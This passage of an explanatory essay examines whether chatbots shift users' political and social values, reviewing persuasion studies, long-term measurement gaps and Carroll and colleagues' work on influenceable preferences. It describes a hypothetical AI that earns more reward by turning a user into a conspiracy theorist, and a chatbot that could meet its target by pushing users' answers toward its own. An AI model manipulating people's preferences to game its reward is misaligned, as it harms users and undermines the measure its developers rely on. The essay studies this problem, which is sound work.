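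Using a different chatbot may not help much. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues and found that the models had very similar biases on most of the issues.

### Why the effect may be small

Families and schools influence people for years, mostly while they are young. Adults' values are harder to change. Even marriage or a first child made no substantive difference to the political views that Keskintürk studied, so a few minutes with a chatbot would need to have a larger effect than those events to matter much.

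Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons to expect little effect. People pay limited attention to politics and already have opinions, and the researchers paid participants to have long conversations that few would choose to have. They argue that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. Even among adults under 30, only 15 per cent told Pew that they ever get news from chatbots.

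Suppose 49 per cent of adults in the invented country used chatbots, as in America, and each user had one conversation that raised their acceptance of divorce by 1.9 points, with lasting effect. The national average would rise by about 0.9 points. The existing trend adds as much in a year and a half.

However, parents and teachers disagree with one another, so much of their influence cancels out in a national average, whereas the influence of chatbots adds up if most of them lean the same way. People may also talk to a chatbot hundreds of times. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026), a data set in which people discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks, begins to do this, but covers only climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. None of these studies compares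 chatbots directly with family, school or other media.

### What researchers have not measured

Researchers have hardly begun to measure the values of people who use chatbots heavily for years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the controlled studies that follow users over time. The studies it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence. Psychologists have well-tested questionnaires on basic values, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend using such scales to track shifts in users' perspectives.

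A panel could do this by asking people every year about their values and chatbot use. It would need to start before people become heavy users, since those who talk to chatbots every day may have had different values to begin with. It would also need to include teenagers and follow them well into adulthood, to show whether an early influence lasts. Finding people to compare with heavy users is getting harder, because only a third of Americans under 30 now say they don't use chatbots, and these non-users may hear the same ideas from friends who do.

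Random assignment would solve the problem of different starting values, but few people would accept being told for ten years which chatbot to use or avoid. Mitchell and colleagues add that participants drop out of long studies and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

### Preferences that a system can influence

Even perfect measurements of people's values would not show which values a system should match once it has influenced them. Most methods of training AI treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's beliefs, wants and emotions make up a *cognitive state*, and people in different states score the same action differently. The system's actions can move a person from one state to another.

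In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it at +100. If developers reward the AI with the sum of Bob's scores, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than leaving him alone earns. No behaviour is best for Bob both before and after he changes, because at first he would want the AI never to show him this content and later he would want it always to do so.

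Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Four of the rules resemble ways of choosing which values an AI should match, though the paper is about individuals, not societies.

| Preferences that count | Similar value target | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | A current average, never updated | It can entrench old preferences |
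| Those at each moment | A current average, updated constantly | It can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | The values people end up with | It ignores objections people had before the system changed them |
| Those people would have had without the system | A forecast for a country without chatbots | It gives up improvements that the system could bring |

A developer who fits a chatbot to one survey doesn't reward it for changing people's values, so any influence is a side effect. If the developer instead trains the chatbot to match what its users will say later, the chatbot can succeed by predicting their answers or by moving those answers towards its own.

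The fourth rule would not fully remove the loop. In the invented country, it would set the target at 50 per cent in 2030 and 56 in 2040, the figures without a chatbot. Nobody can observe those figures in a real country. Researchers could extend the trend from before chatbots existed, but they would have to assume which causes of change would have continued. Even with the right figures, a chatbot that always gives the 2030 answer would slow later change, just as one that matched the 2020 average did.

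Therefore, no target is neutral once a system can influence the people it is matched to. The three targets in the first table lead to averages between 54.8 and 57.3 per cent in 2040. A developer can't choose between them by asking which one matches the public in 2040, because the public's views will partly depend on the choice.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that accepts some influence. A system may act only if the person, in every state they could reach, would think the result at least as good as having no system. Like Yudkowsky's rule for friends, this would probably allow a chatbot to correct a factual mistake about divorce but not to wear down a settled objection to it. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing, so it may forbid too much. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of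 whose preferences count.
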